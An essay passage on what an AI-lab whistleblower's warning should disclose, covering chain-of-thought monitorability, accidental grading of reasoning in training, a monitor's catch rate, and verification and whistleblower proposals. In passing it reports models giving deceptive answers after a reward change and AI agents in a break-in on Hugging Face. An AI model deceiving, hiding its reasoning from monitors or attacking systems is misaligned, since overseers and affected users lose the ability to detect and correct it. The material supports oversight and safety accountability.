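
The statement about recurrent depth makes two claims: that the company uses the technique, and that the technique made the reasoning harder to read. A rival could profit from knowing the first, because the technique makes models cheaper to run and many businesses are complaining about the cost of the best ones, according to Fortune (2026).

The second claim may be wrong. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, who studied the problem at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to models becoming more intelligent rather than to "architecture changes". An employee who hasn't seen a comparison of the model with and without the technique should write that the change came "after" a design decision, not "because of" it.

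Reporting only the effect would leave out the company's choice to change the design. The public should know about that choice because other companies could make the same one. The phrase "a deliberate design change" includes this fact but omits the name. It falls between the measured size and the kind of cause, two of the four levels of detail in a technical warning.

The exact reward recipe should not be public. It would save a rival from repeating a failed experiment, and someone could use it to train a deceptive model on purpose. But describing only a recipe's effect has a drawback, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* illustrates with a case from OpenAI. OpenAI had found that some of the AI models that scored answers in training could see the chains of thought behind those answers. It disclosed that this affected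 1.5% of training episodes for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of episodes for three of its models.

These percentages don't show how strongly the mistake affected the model, because that also depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI omitted as commercially sensitive. The reviewer called this total "the most important fact about the situation that is not stated", and roughly guessed that it was ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected scores, the mistake would then have influenced training on up to 1.5 billion tokens. With the same percentages but a hundredth as much training, the figure would be 15 million.

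OpenAI partly solved this problem by comparing the released models with experiments in which grading models' reasoning had not made them hide it. It said that all but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any of the released models. This puts an upper limit on the exposure without revealing the total. The reviewer found the comparison compelling for the changes OpenAI had tested for, but less so for rare changes, such as a model no longer mentioning a harmful goal. Overall, OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's concern about the mistake.

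The employee can use the same technique. In the public version, the employee could state that deceptive answers rose from 2% to 11% of test questions after a change to the rewards, and that the company used the new rewards in more training episodes than any published experiment on the problem. A specialist could then judge whether the published research applies, without the warning giving competitors the training recipe.

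### The data mix, the launch date and the security hole

The employee can leave out the data mix because no other statement in the warning depends on it. Leaving it all out would be wrong if the data caused the danger. For example, if the company had promised to exclude research on making viruses more infectious and then included it, the employee should report that category and the broken promise, but still leave out the proportions and the other sources.

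"Within weeks" is precise enough for a newspaper reader. An official deciding whether to intervene before the launch needs the exact date, and can receive it in confidence.

The employee should withhold the details of the security hole, whether or not they have commercial value, because a thief could use them. But the employee can tell the public that the hole exists. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, follows a similar practice. Willis (2025) explains that about a week after reporting a flaw to the company responsible, the team publishes the company's name, the product, the date of the report and the 90-day deadline for repairing the flaw. It publishes no technical details before the deadline.

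The notices can show that a company is slow. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed six unrepaired flaws past their deadlines. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and three of those dated from March.

The security expert Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about announcing flaws early (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). An AI company's server calls for more caution than a phone. Willis argues that nobody should be surprised that complex software has flaws, so attackers learn little from an alert about a phone. But an alert that one company's weights could be stolen gives them a reason to search that company's systems. The employee should therefore write only that the company has known about a serious security hole since January and has not repaired it, leaving out the server and what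 it protects.

Waiting is also risky. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AI can turn a software patch into a working attack in 30 minutes. It also passes on the advice that whoever finds a flaw is probably no longer the only one who knows about it. The employee should give the full details to the company's security team at once, and to a regulator if the team does nothing.

### The rewritten warning

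The public version might read as follows.

> The company plans to release a new model within weeks. It has not run the biological weapons evaluation that its published framework requires. Executives cut testing from six weeks to nine days and overruled the head of safety, who objected to the release. The company promised outside testers a month with every new model and gave them no access to this one. Nobody told the board that the model had failed a test for deception. The company monitored only 40% of test runs, and some of the others gave the model internet access. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning catches 55% of planted misbehaviour, down from 80% for the previous model. The fall came after a deliberate design change. After a separate change to the training rewards, deceptive answers rose from 2% to 11% of test questions. The company used these rewards in more training episodes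 than any published experiment on the problem. It has known about a serious security hole since January and has not repaired it.

Only the data mix is completely gone from the example. The share removed isn't evidence about real warnings, because the example is invented and its writer chose what to include.

The rewrite prevents researchers elsewhere from testing whether recurrent depth is the cause, or checking whether their own models have the same problem. Another developer might adopt the same rewards without knowing that they had produced deception. The company could call the security hole trivial, and no outsider could contradict it. A confidential version for California's attorney general could restore the cause, the launch date and the location of the hole. It should describe the reward recipe only as far as the suspected violation requires, because it is unsettled whether the law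 protects an employee who discloses more of the core technology than that.

### Removing too much

A nervous lawyer might shorten the warning to "The company is rushing an unsafe model to market and ignoring its own experts." That sentence contains no trade secret, but it also gives readers nothing to check. The company could reply that it takes safety seriously, and readers would have no way to tell which claim was true.

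The fears that OpenAI and Anthropic staff shared with Axios in November come close to this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources, which makes the fears hard to dismiss, but a regulator would still need a specific decision to investigate.

Companies can also remove too much when they write about their own failures. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) compared OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts of the July break-in. Hugging Face's was a few pages shorter but included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's 37-page account omitted code, the agents' actual messages and the prompt its researchers had given the agents. Without the prompt, readers can't judge whether the instructions encouraged the attack. OpenAI did give METR and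 Redwood Research about 1,300 transcripts, so outsiders could check part of its account.

The employee can avoid this mistake by putting in each sentence something the company could confirm or deny, such as a named test, a number or a broken promise. In the confidential version, the employee can also say where the proof is. "The minutes of the release meeting record the objection" gives an investigator a document to ask for without the employee having to copy it.

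### Treating "not a trade secret" as "free to publish"

Information that isn't a trade secret can still be unsafe to publish. The skipped evaluation probably isn't a trade secret under the law, but the employee has almost certainly signed an agreement that covers it. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that companies can neutralise a whistleblower law with broad nondisclosure agreements unless the law makes them unenforceable. Publishing information that isn't a trade secret can also cause harm, as the security hole shows.

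The five questions therefore help decide what a warning should contain, but not whether the employee may send it. The employee could still lose their job if the rewritten version went to a journalist. They should talk to a lawyer first, and can test the technical claims without revealing them. AIWI's Third Opinion service takes anonymous questions from AI employees, puts them to independent experts and passes back the answers. Without naming the company or giving the 40% figure, the employee could ask how worrying it would be if a developer did not monitor some test runs that had internet access.

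### A boundary for international agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler way to divide a warning. A whistleblower programme is one of its six methods for countries to check that others are obeying an agreement on AI. An inspector and the inspected organisation would agree in advance on what employees may disclose. They could protect "high-level descriptions of potential violations and information to investigate further", but exclude digital transfers of models, data or code unless the technology used keeps them confidential.

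Most of the example falls clearly on one side of that boundary. The seven statements about testing, monitoring and readability are high-level descriptions, and the name of the architecture probably is too. A file containing the reward code would be excluded. But the boundary depends partly on the form of the information, which often doesn't affect its value to a rival. An employee could recite the main settings of the reward recipe in a minute without transferring any code, or list the proportions of the data mix without transferring any data.

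The recipients also differ. Baker and colleagues have in mind narrow, private reports to an inspector, so their boundary can include technical leads that would be unwise to give a newspaper. But the inspector might work for a rival country, which is a good reason not to share files. A state attorney general doesn't compete with the company and could safely see more.

The paper also suggests how an employee could use the reward recipe as evidence without giving it to anyone. The company would load its training code and its declarations onto a computer in a secure room. The employee would compare them while supervised by representatives of both sides, who could not see the screen. The employee could then tell the inspector that a declaration was false without showing the inspector the code. To protect the employee's identity, the company would regularly send many relevant staff to the inspector's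 building for visits of equal length. The researchers admit that a company might still escape detection by confining a violation to a small, loyal group.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would protect people who, in good faith, give member states credible information about violations or other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. It would void any nondisclosure or non-disparagement term that limited such a report. Together, the two proposals would let the fictional employee report the skipped evaluation to an inspector without fear of a contract claim, if the treaty required that evaluation. Neither proposal is in force, and neither would cover the version for the journalist.
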